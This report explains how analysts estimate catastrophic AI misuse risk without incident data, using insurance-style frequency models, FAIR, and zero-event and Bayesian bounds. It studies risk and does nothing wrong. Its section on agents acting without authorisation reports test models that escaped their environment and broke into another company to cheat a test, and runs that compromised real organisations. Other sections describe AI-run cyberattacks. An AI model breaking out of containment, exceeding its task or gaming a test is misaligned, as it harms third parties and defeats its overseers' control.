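# Estimating Catastrophic Misuse Risk from Frontier AI without Incident Data

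## What is being estimated, and which data are missing?

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) means people using an AI system to cause harm on a very large scale, e.g. by engineering an epidemic or releasing a destructive computer worm. This report follows *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) in using "misuse" for cases in which an AI system assists a human actor in causing harm. The main concern is frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models. Developers must decide whether to release such a system, to whom and with which safeguards, and governments must decide what to require of developers. Both decisions depend partly on how likely a catastrophe is and how much the system changes that likelihood.

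Insurers usually answer questions of this kind from past losses. A motor insurer, for example, has data from millions of claims. There is no recorded case of an AI-enabled attack on a catastrophic scale, so estimates draw on attacks that didn't involve AI, smaller attacks that did, tests of what AI systems can do, and the judgement of specialists.

### Risk and expected annual harm

In ordinary speech a risk is something bad that might happen. Risk analysts treat it as a quantity. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as the harm that arises from a certain sequence of events. They calculate it by multiplying how often something sets the sequence off, how probable it is that the sequence runs to its end, and how much harm follows. Anterola and colleagues apply the same product to each type of attack:

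expected annual harm = N × P × h

N is the attempt rate, the number of attacks that people start in a year. P is the success probability, and h is the average harm per successful attack. The result is the average harm per year, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

Suppose criminals try a certain fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected annual harm is $20 million. An attack that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any given year and would cost $20 billion has the same expected annual harm. An analyst can check the first estimate against a single year of police reports. But even if the second estimate were wrong by a factor of ten, the observed loss would still be zero in almost every year.

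### Baseline risk, marginal risk and uplift

Fraud, hacking and biological weapons all existed before AI systems could help with them. The baseline risk is the risk without the AI capability in question, and the marginal risk is what the capability adds. Anterola and colleagues calculate the marginal risk by subtracting the baseline harm from the harm with AI for each type of attack and adding up the differences.

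In the fraud example, suppose a chatbot allows criminals to make 1,500 attempts a year and raises their probability of success to 3%. Expected annual harm rises to $45 million, so the marginal risk is $25 million. The extra attempts alone would have added $10 million, as would the higher success rate alone. The remaining $5 million arises because the extra attempts also succeed more often. An estimate that includes only one of these changes is therefore too low.

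Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's performance that comes from using AI. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds differ from probabilities, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, this ratio would mean about 34% in the AI group. A separate trial with 153 participants tested laboratory work, using models from mid-2025, and found no significant effect of AI on completing the several stages. Uplift therefore depends on the task, and AI can greatly improve written protocols with no measurable gain in laboratory work.

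It also depends on the threat actor, meaning the person, group or state that might carry out an attack. CSIS compares an actor's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place. An AI system can explain uranium enrichment to a novice, but the novice still has no centrifuges or uranium. A state with scientists and a civilian nuclear industry might gain more from the same explanation because it already has more of the other resources it needs.

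### A working definition of catastrophe

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, provides a usable threshold. The law, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death of or serious injury to more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. Anterola and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act uses the same figures.

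Because the definition requires a single incident, it excludes harms such as ordinary online fraud, which costs many billions of dollars a year in total, though no one fraud is large enough to qualify. The definition also has no upper limit, so an attack with 51 serious injuries and a pandemic with millions of deaths both count. One overall probability of "catastrophe" is therefore less informative than a separate probability for each of several sizes of harm.

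The legal definition in SB 53 also excludes some harms that meet its size thresholds. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if the model provides expert-level assistance, but it covers cyberattacks only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. If a gang used an AI system to write a worm, directed each step itself and destroyed $2 billion of property, the cyberattack clause arguably wouldn't apply. An estimate of misuse has to include such a case, so the working definition here keeps the size thresholds and drops the condition on oversight.

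SB 53 contains its own version of marginal risk. Information that a model provides does not count if it is publicly accessible in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). The implied baseline is a world without such models. A developer that instead compares its new system with rival systems already on the market will report a smaller marginal risk.

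### Why a benchmark score is not a risk

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Anterola and colleagues, for example, use results from a practice range in which AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools) attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Developers rely on such tests to decide when a system has reached a capability threshold, the level of ability at which they have promised further safeguards.

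Murray and colleagues object that these thresholds concern capabilities, which are only the source of risk. In the formula above, a benchmark score bears mainly on P. It gives no information about how many people want to mount the attack, how often they would try, which targets they would choose or how much harm a successful attack would cause. Two systems with identical scores can pose very different risks if one is open to anyone and the other only to a few vetted security firms.

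Even for P, the inference is loose. Anterola and colleagues call the range the best available public proxy for this kind of ability, but they do not treat it as a direct estimate of success in real cybercrime. The tests start from a fixed point of entry to keep results comparable, whereas a criminal must first find a way in. To estimate risk from a score, an analyst must specify the actor and the harmful outcome, then establish whether a lack of the tested skill was what had been holding that actor back.

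### The data that exist

Cybercrime has the best data, but its total cost is still uncertain. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues regard that as a lower bound and put the global figure at about $500 billion a year, based on a 2026 estimate by Lukošiūtė, Halstead and Righetti with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The global figure also includes spending on defence, so the two are not directly comparable. The tenfold interval for the most frequent kind of attack suggests that estimates for rare kinds will also be very uncertain.

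*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), an online list of published reports, is the most extensive public count of attacks in which AI played a part. It contained 289 entries from January 2023 to 17 November 2026.

| Kind of attack | All attacks on record | Attacks with reported AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent cybercrime | Many: 859,532 complaints to the FBI in 2024 alone | 289 published reports since 2023, in the count of *AI Hacking Incidents* |
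| Very large cyberattacks | A handful, such as WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017 | None known |
| Biological attacks causing an epidemic | None in the modern terrorist record | None known |

Data become scarcer as the severity of harm increases. Murray and colleagues point out that the absence of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk, but this falls short of an estimate. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biology, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support a numerical estimate and listed the missing evidence instead. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, similarly distinguish misuse, which already causes tangible harm, from catastrophic risks, whose triggering conditions are not yet well enough understood.

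The 289 entries also need careful interpretation. The yearly counts are 5, 27, 80 and, for 2026 up to mid-November, 177. This rise may reflect both more attacks and more attention from security firms and journalists, and the list provides no way to separate the two. Its compilers grade 146 entries as confirmed, and 201 rely on a single independent publisher. The entries also vary widely, from state espionage to fraud with cloned voices. AI assisted a human in 197 of them and ran the attack on its own in 25.

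Official reporting will supply only some of the missing data. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual, anonymised report on the "critical safety incidents" it has reviewed under SB 53. The term covers catastrophic harm that has already happened, deaths or injuries after the theft of a model or a loss of control over it, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer. It does not cover ordinary misuse, from which an analyst could learn about attempt rates.

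### Attacks by people using AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and stole data from several, according to OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025). Some researchers questioned Anthropic's claim that the attack was 90% autonomous, according to press coverage in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue.

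Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that about 67% of the accounts used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malware, and 6.5% used it to move around inside a network after breaking in. The share that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. The analysis covered only the bans with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the percentages may not hold for the rest.

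In May 2026, Google described an attacker who had a tool for exploiting a previously unknown software flaw and planned to use it widely. Google believed AI had helped to develop the tool, and its *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* says early discovery may have prevented its widespread use. On 16 November, Google announced what its analysts believe is the first attack that AI ran from end to end. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the system compares software before and after a security update, infers which flaw the update repaired, then writes an attack and launches it against sites that have not yet updated. Google found stolen data on the same server as the system, but the facts that matter most for estimating N or P are missing. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks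 Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not disclose the number of victims or establish that the system's own attacks had obtained the data.

Another November case provides some figures for both targets and successes, which published reports seldom give together. The security company Acronis traced attacks on hundreds of organisations in 11 countries to one person with 12 AI agents. In Thailand, the agents identified 489 targets across 45 universities and took data from three of them, according to Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks*. AI companies' own data would miss part of this case. Commercial models refused the requests to attack, so the hacker turned to weaker models on his or her own machines, where no provider could observe the activity or ban the account.

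The harm in these accounts is mostly stolen data and credentials. In November 2026, India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, also warned of AI-assisted attacks that had triggered unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). These are all serious crimes, but the harm they caused is far below the SB 53 limits.

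### Agents acting without authorisation

Other incidents in 2026 had no human attacker. In July OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had compromised real organisations in six of them, across three incidents, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs.

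On 16 October three US agencies published voluntary guidance that calls such events "control incidents", meaning significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, without direction from an operator or an adversary. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* distinguishes these incidents from misuse. Adding the two together would distort both estimates, because the attempt rate in a misuse model depends on how many people want to do harm, while the rate of control incidents depends on how many tasks laboratories run and how well they isolate them.

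Unlike most misuse reports, reports of control incidents include a known number of trials. The rates are about one run in 23,500 for Anthropic and one in 12 for the British institute. Much of the difference comes from what each body counted and how it tested. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organisations, while the institute counted any unauthorised action, deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards. Neither rate measures how often incidents happen when products are in ordinary use. For estimating misuse, the incidents are chiefly useful as evidence of capability, since a model that can break into a real company unasked could presumably do so for a criminal who got past its safeguards.

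### Two kinds of model

A frequency model multiplies the attempt rate, the success probability and the damage per success for a whole class of attacks, as an insurer would. It works best when comparable attacks are common enough to count, as in cybercrime.

A scenario model follows one kind of attack step by step, from the attacker's capability and access to the eventual harm, with a probability for each step. It can describe an attack that nobody has carried out, but specialists then have to estimate many of the probabilities.

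## How does an insurance-style frequency model work?

Insurers have to set money aside for next year's claims without knowing how many will arrive or how large each will be. They usually model the number of losses and the size of losses separately, then combine the results. Frequency models of AI misuse use the same structure and assumptions.

### Frequency, severity and total loss

In Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), frequency means the number of claims per policy, and severity means the average cost per claim. Claims follow losses, so an insurer's frequency excludes failed attacks. It corresponds to N × P in the earlier formula, the attempt rate times the success probability.

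The compound Poisson model is the simplest way to combine the two. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from frontier AI, write it as

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss over t years, and each Z is the size of one loss. N(t) is the number of losses, not attempts, in that time. It follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently at a constant average rate. If that rate is λ per year, the expected number of losses over t years is λt. The sizes all come from the same distribution, regardless of how many losses occur.

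Two standard results follow for a single year:

average total loss = λ × E[Z]

variance of total loss = λ × E[Z²]

E[Z] is the average size of a loss and E[Z²] is the average of the squared sizes. The variance measures how widely yearly totals scatter around their average. Because the variance depends on squared sizes, a loss 100 times larger than another contributes 100 times as much to the average but 10,000 times as much to the variance.

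*The Calculation of Aggregate Loss Distributions* (Heckman and Meyers, 1983) builds the distribution of total losses from separate distributions for claim counts and claim sizes. Modelers fit the two separately mainly because yearly totals hide most of the information. Ten years of records provide ten totals, but at 20 losses a year they provide 200 loss sizes. A total of $40 million could also come from 20 ordinary losses or one very large one, which have different implications for the following year. Some changes also affect only the number of losses or only their size. Better backups, for example, make a ransomware attack cheaper to recover from without making attacks rarer.

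The count is often the harder part to fit because each year supplies one observation, the number of policyholders changes, and some losses are discovered only later. Actuaries therefore often choose the form of the count distribution partly by judgement.

### Threat, vulnerability and damage

Security analysts separate attempts from successes because some measures, such as arrests, reduce the number of attempts, while others, such as software updates, reduce the share that succeed. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), by Willis, Morral and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, uses a version of the product N × P × h. It calls the success probability (P) "vulnerability" and the average harm per success (h) "consequence". In place of the attempt rate (N), it uses "threat", the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specified period. Critics object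 that the terms are not independent, because attackers choose their targets with the defences in mind, but published estimates of harm from AI-enabled cybercrime use the same product.

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a widely used method in cybersecurity, divides these terms further. The table uses invented figures and the definitions in the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025).

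| FAIR factor | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact frequency | How often attackers are in a position to act against the target | 10,000 a year |
| Probability of action | Share of contacts that lead to an attack | 4% |
| Threat event frequency | Attacks started per year | 400 |
| Susceptibility (vulnerability) | Share of attacks that cause a loss | 5% |
| Loss event frequency | Losses per year | 20 |
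| Primary loss | Direct cost of each loss | $1.5 million |
| Secondary loss | Cost of reactions by customers, regulators and others | 25% chance of $2 million |
| Loss magnitude | Average total cost per loss | $2 million |

The product of 400 attempts, 5% success and $2 million per success is $40 million a year.

The finer division helps identify which factors an AI system affects. Under FAIR, a rational attacker's probability of action depends on the perceived value, effort and danger of attacking. An AI system that reduces the effort could therefore raise the attempt rate even if each attack were no more likely to succeed.

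Susceptibility depends on the attacker's capability and the strength of the defences. FAIR expresses capability as a percentile of the whole population of attackers. If defences stop everyone below the 95th percentile and attackers come evenly from the whole range, 5% of attacks succeed. An AI system that improved every attacker equally would leave their ranking unchanged, so the analyst would have to record the change as weaker defences. Lowering the defences from the 95th to the 90th percentile would double both susceptibility and expected loss.

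FAIR lets analysts take their numbers from security logs, industry data or expert judgement. They can also stop at any level, e.g. by estimating 400 attempts directly instead of breaking that number down further. *Modelling cyber risk*, an article on Risk.net, reports the complaint that the results are still guesswork. The complaint is justified where data are missing, since splitting an unknown quantity into two others doesn't make either known. But the split does show which number two analysts disagree about.

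### Why the average says little about the worst years

Decisions about catastrophe depend mainly on the tail of the distribution, the rare years with very large losses. A common measure of the tail is the 1-in-200-year loss, the annual total that losses exceed in only 0.5% of years. The next table applies the compound Poisson model to four distributions of damage, with the same 20 losses a year and $2 million average.

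| Damage per successful attack | 1-in-200-year total | Single attacks costing $1 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Always $2 million | $64 million | Never |
| Exponential: large losses become rare quickly | $78 million | Practically never |
| Pareto: large losses become rare slowly | About $210 million | Once in about 2,900 years |
| $1 million in 999 cases out of 1,000, $1 billion in the other | About $1.02 billion | Once in 50 years |

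When every loss is $2 million, only the number of losses varies. A Poisson count with an average of 20 exceeds 32 in slightly less than 0.5% of years, so the 1-in-200-year total is 32 losses, or $64 million. In the Pareto case, the probability that a loss exceeds x million dollars is (0.67/x)^1.5 for any x above 0.67, so doubling x makes exceeding it about 2.8 times less likely. In the last row, 20 losses a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the extreme outcome, produce a billion-dollar attack every 50 years on average. Because that is more often than once in 200 years, the 1-in-200-year total must include one.

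All four rows have an expected annual harm of about $40 million, but the 1-in-200-year total is 16 times as large in the last row as in the first. Readers can't tell from the average alone whether an attack on the scale of California's $1 billion threshold is impossible or will probably happen within a lifetime.

Willis and colleagues cite a warning that expected values often misrepresent the risk of rare and extreme events. They still used the expected value, partly because estimates of the tail depend heavily on assumptions when there is little history. The FAIR Institute allows analysts to report the probability that losses will exceed a stated amount instead, which suits a legal threshold better. Estimates of the tail remain uncertain under this approach, but readers can see that uncertainty.

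### What past data contribute

An insurer can estimate the rate of losses quite quickly from past losses. For example, 100 losses in five years give an estimate of 20 a year with a standard error of about two, provided the rate did not change during those years.

Fitting the tail takes far more data. Suppose the last row of the table describes the true distribution. Ten years of records would contain about 200 losses, with an 82% chance that none was a billion-dollar attack. Without such an attack on record, an analyst would put the average loss at $1 million, half the true figure, and would have no sign that larger losses were possible. Analysts usually respond by choosing a family of curves, such as the Pareto, fitting it to the larger losses on record and extrapolating. The estimate for unseen losses then depends on the choice of curve.

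Carpenter and colleagues point out that before fitting a distribution of damage, an analyst must specify it, which requires knowing something about what could go wrong. They argue that for frontier AI, no one has yet imagined some of the relevant events. An analyst can't use records to add a missing event until it has happened.

Analysts can also test the model against later data. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage, which the analyst can review if yearly harm shows no such rise. A prediction about the tail is much harder to check. Suppose a model gives $64 million as the 1-in-200-year loss. If the model is right, there is a 95% chance that ten years will pass without a larger yearly total. If such totals really occur once in 20 years, the chance is still 60%, so ten years without one are only weak evidence that the model is right.

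Cyber losses are poorly recorded. Currat, Perry and Yong (2026), staff of the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, explain in *Cyber insurance unpacked* that firms under-report incidents because of reputational and legal worries. Some losses surface months after the initial break-in. Insurers also rely on proprietary claims databases, so outsiders struggle to validate the pricing models. Currat and colleagues could not say whether the lack of data makes cyber insurance too cheap or too expensive. Cautious insurers may charge extra for uncertainty, but they may also have charged too little for the risk of a truly systemic event because none has happened so far.

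### How AI strains the assumptions

The compound Poisson model assumes that incidents occur at a stable rate and that the size of each loss is independent of the other losses and of how often incidents occur. Security versions make similar assumptions. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, a technical standard based on FAIR, assumes that the risk factors are independent and identically distributed. These assumptions are more plausible when thousands of criminals work separately with different tools than when many of them use the same AI system.

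**The model needs a stable rate.** The release of a new system can change many attackers' abilities within days, so earlier loss data may be out of date. Rates already seem to be changing. Munich Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), found that publicly reported ransomware attacks rose by nearly 50% in 2025, according to The Star's *Munich Re* (2026). Clients of the insurance broker Marsh reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, up from 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows*.

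With a constant Poisson rate, two fortnights chosen at random would almost never differ that much. But Marsh chose which fortnights to compare, and one widely exploited flaw could also have caused a cluster of incidents. A Marsh executive attributed a significant number of the incidents to AI but did not say how many.

Uncertainty about the rate also enlarges the tail. Suppose the expected number of losses next year is either 10 or 30, with equal probability. The overall average is still 20, but if each loss is $2 million, the 1-in-200-year total rises from $64 million to $86 million.

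**Independent losses.** Insurance works when losses are largely independent, because the premiums of many customers can then pay for the losses of a few. Accumulation is the opposite case, in which one event causes losses to many policyholders at once. Suppose the targets of the 400 attempts all share a flaw. In one year out of 20, an AI system finds the flaw and every attempt succeeds. In the other 19 years, none do. The average is still 20 successes and $40 million a year, but the bad year costs $800 million.

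Real cases have some of these features. In *Agentic AI and the law*, Artzt and deVadoss discuss an attack that the security firm Sysdig reported in July 2026. Sysdig believes it was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. The agent combined more than 600 actions, but it got in through a flaw that already had a patch and credentials that nobody had changed. Many other systems have the same weaknesses, and the attack cost little more than running the agent.

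Unknown flaws in common software could affect still more firms. Before announcing its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, Anthropic used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws across every major operating system and web browser. Currat and colleagues say 99% of these were still unpatched, and warn that an attacker with a similar model could cause losses at thousands of insured organisations at once. Sharing a system can also work against attackers, because when the provider closes a loophole, they all lose the same help on the same day.

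Currat and colleagues conclude that models based on frequency and severity are likely to underestimate such dependencies. Actuaries can add these dependencies with copulas, which are functions that describe how several random quantities vary together, or with network models, in which a loss at one firm makes losses at connected firms more likely. Both methods need estimates of how strongly extreme losses are linked, but there is very little evidence about this.

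**Damage independent of frequency.** The same AI system might help criminals attack more firms and do more harm to each one. Suppose half of all years bring 10 losses of $1 million each and the other half bring 30 losses of $3 million each. Multiplying the yearly averages, 20 losses and $2 million, again gives $40 million a year. The true average is $50 million, because the larger losses come in the years with more losses. AI could also change the kind of damage. In the Sysdig case, the agent displayed the encryption key once and then discarded it, so paying a ransom could not have restored the data. Past ransomware claims may be a poor guide to the cost of such attacks, because victims in those cases could often pay to recover their data.

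### How insurers treat AI-driven losses

Insurers have so far kept most AI-enabled attacks within ordinary cyber cover. Currat and colleagues reported in June 2026 that most cyber policies did not yet exclude AI risks, and that Munich Re considered the risks then covered manageable. Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026) forecasts that AI agents will at first increase the number of attacks more than the damage each one causes. In the compound Poisson model, this means a higher λ with the same distribution of damage, which an insurer can handle by raising premiums. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance at a Crossroads* (2026) reports a similar finding from Swiss Re, another large reinsurer, that AI is amplifying familiar cyber risks rather than creating entirely new categories of loss.

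In *AI turns cyber from a frequency story into an accumulation one*, Ford (2026), an executive at CyberCube, which models cyber catastrophes for insurers, instead emphasizes losses that share a cause. The difference matters greatly for the tail. Doubling the number of independent $2 million losses raises the 1-in-200-year total from $64 million to about $115 million, far below the $800 million that a single shared flaw caused in the example above. Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer, since Munich Re wants to sell more cyber cover and CyberCube sells accumulation models. Their views are partly compatible, because Munich Re's forecast covers only the near term and its report accepts that accumulation modelling may need to change as firms come to depend on the same digital suppliers.

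Insurers already use more than claims data to estimate the largest losses. Currat and colleagues describe catastrophe models, mostly from three vendors, that simulate many possible events, such as cloud outages and ransomware outbreaks, and add up the losses across an insurer's policies. The simulation produces a distribution of losses, but the events and their probabilities rest partly on expert judgement. Vendors' models can give different results for the same policies. In 2025 CyberCube and Munich Re published a survey of 93 cybersecurity professionals on how widespread malware and cloud failures might unfold, which is the sort of evidence such models need. Terrorism insurers in the United States similarly estimate their losses using hypothetical attacks.

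AI-specific work is at an earlier stage. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026) has listed ways AI could cause losses in different classes of insurance, including a terrorist attack with an AI-controlled drone and an AI-assisted cyberattack on an aircraft's entertainment system. In September 2026 CyberCube published a framework with six families of AI events. *CyberCube Built The AI Coverage Map* (Hinton, 2026) describes the framework's grid, which sets the six families against eleven types of policy. CyberCube left every square blank for insurers to mark as covered, excluded or unclear. An insurer that can't yet fill in the grid doesn't know which losses to include in its model, let alone how often they will happen.

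Insurers' early response to the Mythos announcement focused on policy wordings and exclusions rather than prices, according to Garlick (2026) in *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage*. By August, MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing their cyber policies to account for autonomous agents. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* notes that the shortage of claims data makes such risks hard to price. Outside cyber insurance, the standard general-liability form in most of the United States has allowed insurers to exclude generative-AI risks since January 2026. Artzt and deVadoss report that most large insurers have adopted that wording or a broader exclusion.

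These limits on cover make insurance prices a poor guide to catastrophic risk, because exclusions and payout caps remove much of the tail from the insurer's losses and therefore from the premium. Swiss Re's research institute maintains that extreme cyber accumulation exceeds what private insurers can carry (Hinton 2026, *Swiss Re*). Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that insurance covers only 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. Competition also affects the price. S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* reports that cyber insurance rates have fallen even as threats and potential damage have grown. Premiums may therefore fall because insurers are competing, even when the probability of a catastrophic attack has not changed.

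## What can be inferred when no attack has happened?

The absence of a catastrophic AI-enabled attack so far is some evidence of how probable one is, although insurance data don't show this probability. The record for biological terrorism is fairly long. *From pandemics to preparedness* counts 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, none of which caused an epidemic. Those 50 years put a plausible upper limit on how likely such an attack was to cause an epidemic in any given year, but they don't set a lower limit.

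### An upper bound from zero events

Suppose the probability of an epidemic attack is the same every year, p, and the years are independent. One year passes without an attack with probability 1 − p, and n years in a row do so with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 10%, there would be only a 0.5% chance of 50 quiet years. If p were 1%, the chance would be 61%. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of p that gives the observed record a probability of 5%:

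(1 − p)^50 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

The bound is roughly 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. It follows because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. For 50 years, the rule gives a bound of 6% a year.

Medical researchers use the rule when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 but warns that detecting no events doesn't show that a treatment is harmless. The strength of the evidence also depends on how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. An epidemic is hard to overlook, but its origin can remain uncertain. For example, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, lists the 1977 influenza outbreak as a possible accidental release.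 The length of the record is the bigger problem, because 50 years is short for an event that might happen once in several centuries.

The 6% figure is an upper bound. If the true annual probability were 1 in 1,000, or 1 in a million, 50 years without an attack would still be very likely. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule can assign some unobserved side effects a higher frequency than they really have. Anyone who treats the upper bound as an estimate will also conclude that risk is higher wherever the record is shorter.

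The assumption that years are independent is doubtful for terrorism. A review from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point describes research on Indonesia, the Philippines and Thailand that used a "self-exciting" model, in which each attack temporarily raises the probability of more. It also cites a study of attacks in Israel from 1949 to 2004, in which a long period without an attack signalled lower risk for most places but higher risk for important ones, such as the national capital.

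### How the choice of prior changes the estimate

The rule of three gives no indication of which values below the ceiling are most plausible. A Bayesian estimate does, but it needs a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believed about the rate before seeing the record. For events that follow a Poisson process, the usual choice is a gamma distribution with two parameters, α and β. It works as if the analyst had already seen α events in β years. After n further events in T years, the average of the updated distribution is

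(α + n) / (β + T)

*Probabilistic Frequency Hazard Analysis* (2026) applies this formula to failures in an electricity grid. Some power sources had no failures in the four years of data, so a simple count would have given them a failure rate of zero and removed them from the risk calculation. The formula gives them a small positive rate instead, which comes almost entirely from the prior for that type of source.

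With no events in 50 years, the average is α / (β + 50). A flat prior, under which all rates are equally plausible, has α = 1 and β = 0 and gives 2% a year. The Jeffreys prior has α = 0.5 and β = 0 and gives 1%. *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (2011) recommends the Jeffreys prior because it is consistent whether the analyst estimates the rate of events or the average time between them. A flat prior on the rate is not flat on the time between events, so whether it is neutral depends on which quantity the analyst chose. *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (2011) considers a third supposedly neutral prior, proportional to one divided by the rate, but it doesn't produce a valid probability distribution when there are zero events.

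The table also includes two hypothetical analysts with definite opinions. One starts from the equivalent of one event in 1,000 years, and the other starts from the equivalent of one event in 10 years.

| Prior | Average rate before the record | Average rate after 50 quiet years | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | None | 2% | 6.0% |
| Jeffreys | None | 1% | 3.8% |
| One event in 1,000 years | 0.1% | 0.095% | 0.3% |
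| One event in 10 years | 10% | 1.7% | 5.0% |

A record with no attacks greatly lowers the estimate of an analyst who expected one every decade, but hardly changes the estimate of an analyst who expected one every thousand years. It is therefore good evidence against high rates but can't separate low rates from very low ones.

*Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) explains that the prior can dominate the estimate when an event's true probability is about one divided by the number of observations, or smaller. For a 50-year record, that is a probability of about 2% a year or less. Even a prior with the correct average can mislead. In one simulation, the true probability and the prior's average were both 1 in 1,000, but the resulting intervals contained the true value only about 10% of the time because most of the prior's weight lay close to zero.

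Analysts rely on a prior even when they don't use a formula. The Combating Terrorism Center's review argues that an analyst who supplies a best guess for a missing probability is already using a prior, and that a purely qualitative assessment is also a prior.

### Why a rise would not show up in the record

Suppose AI raises the annual probability of an epidemic attack from 0.3% to 1.5%, which are the median figures from one survey of experts. The risk is now five times higher. The number of years needed for a 95% chance of at least one event is

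log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same expression to calculate how many event-free trials justify treating a probability as practically zero. The result is 199 years for an annual probability of 1.5% and 997 years for 0.3%.

Even the 199 years would not settle whether the risk had risen, because at the old rate of 0.3% there would be a 45% chance of at least one attack in that time. Shorter records are even weaker evidence. The probability of ten years without an attack is 97% at the lower rate and 86% at the higher one, so someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would afterwards put the probability of the lower one at 53%.

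A single attack would be more informative, since it is five times as probable in any given year at the higher rate. But by then the harm the estimate was meant to help prevent would have occurred. This is hardly a problem for common crimes. If fraud attempts rose from 1,000 to 1,500 a year, the increase would be about 16 times the usual random variation in a Poisson count, so one year of data would be enough to detect it.

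### Failed attempts and near misses

Because catastrophes are rare, analysts look for more common events that resemble them, such as failed attempts. Righetti uses a database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) terrorism that lists 581 attempts to obtain a weapon, of which 263 succeeded. For biological agents, 26 of 130 attempts (20%) succeeded.

Most of the 26 successful acquirers weren't trying to start an epidemic. The most common biological agent in records of this kind is ricin, a poison that can't spread from person to person. If all 26 had tried to start an epidemic and failed, the rule of three would put the probability of success below about 11% per attempt, but fewer attempts give a weaker bound.

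Near misses are also hard to interpret. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent roughly $60 million on weapons of mass destruction. It tried to make and spray botulinum toxin but failed, and Righetti reports that contaminated equipment may have been the cause. The failure could mean that biological weapons are beyond even a rich and determined group. It could also mean that a practical laboratory problem stopped the cult, one that a good adviser, human or AI, might have solved. The case counts as one failure under either reading, so identifying the step that failed is more useful than adding the case to a total.

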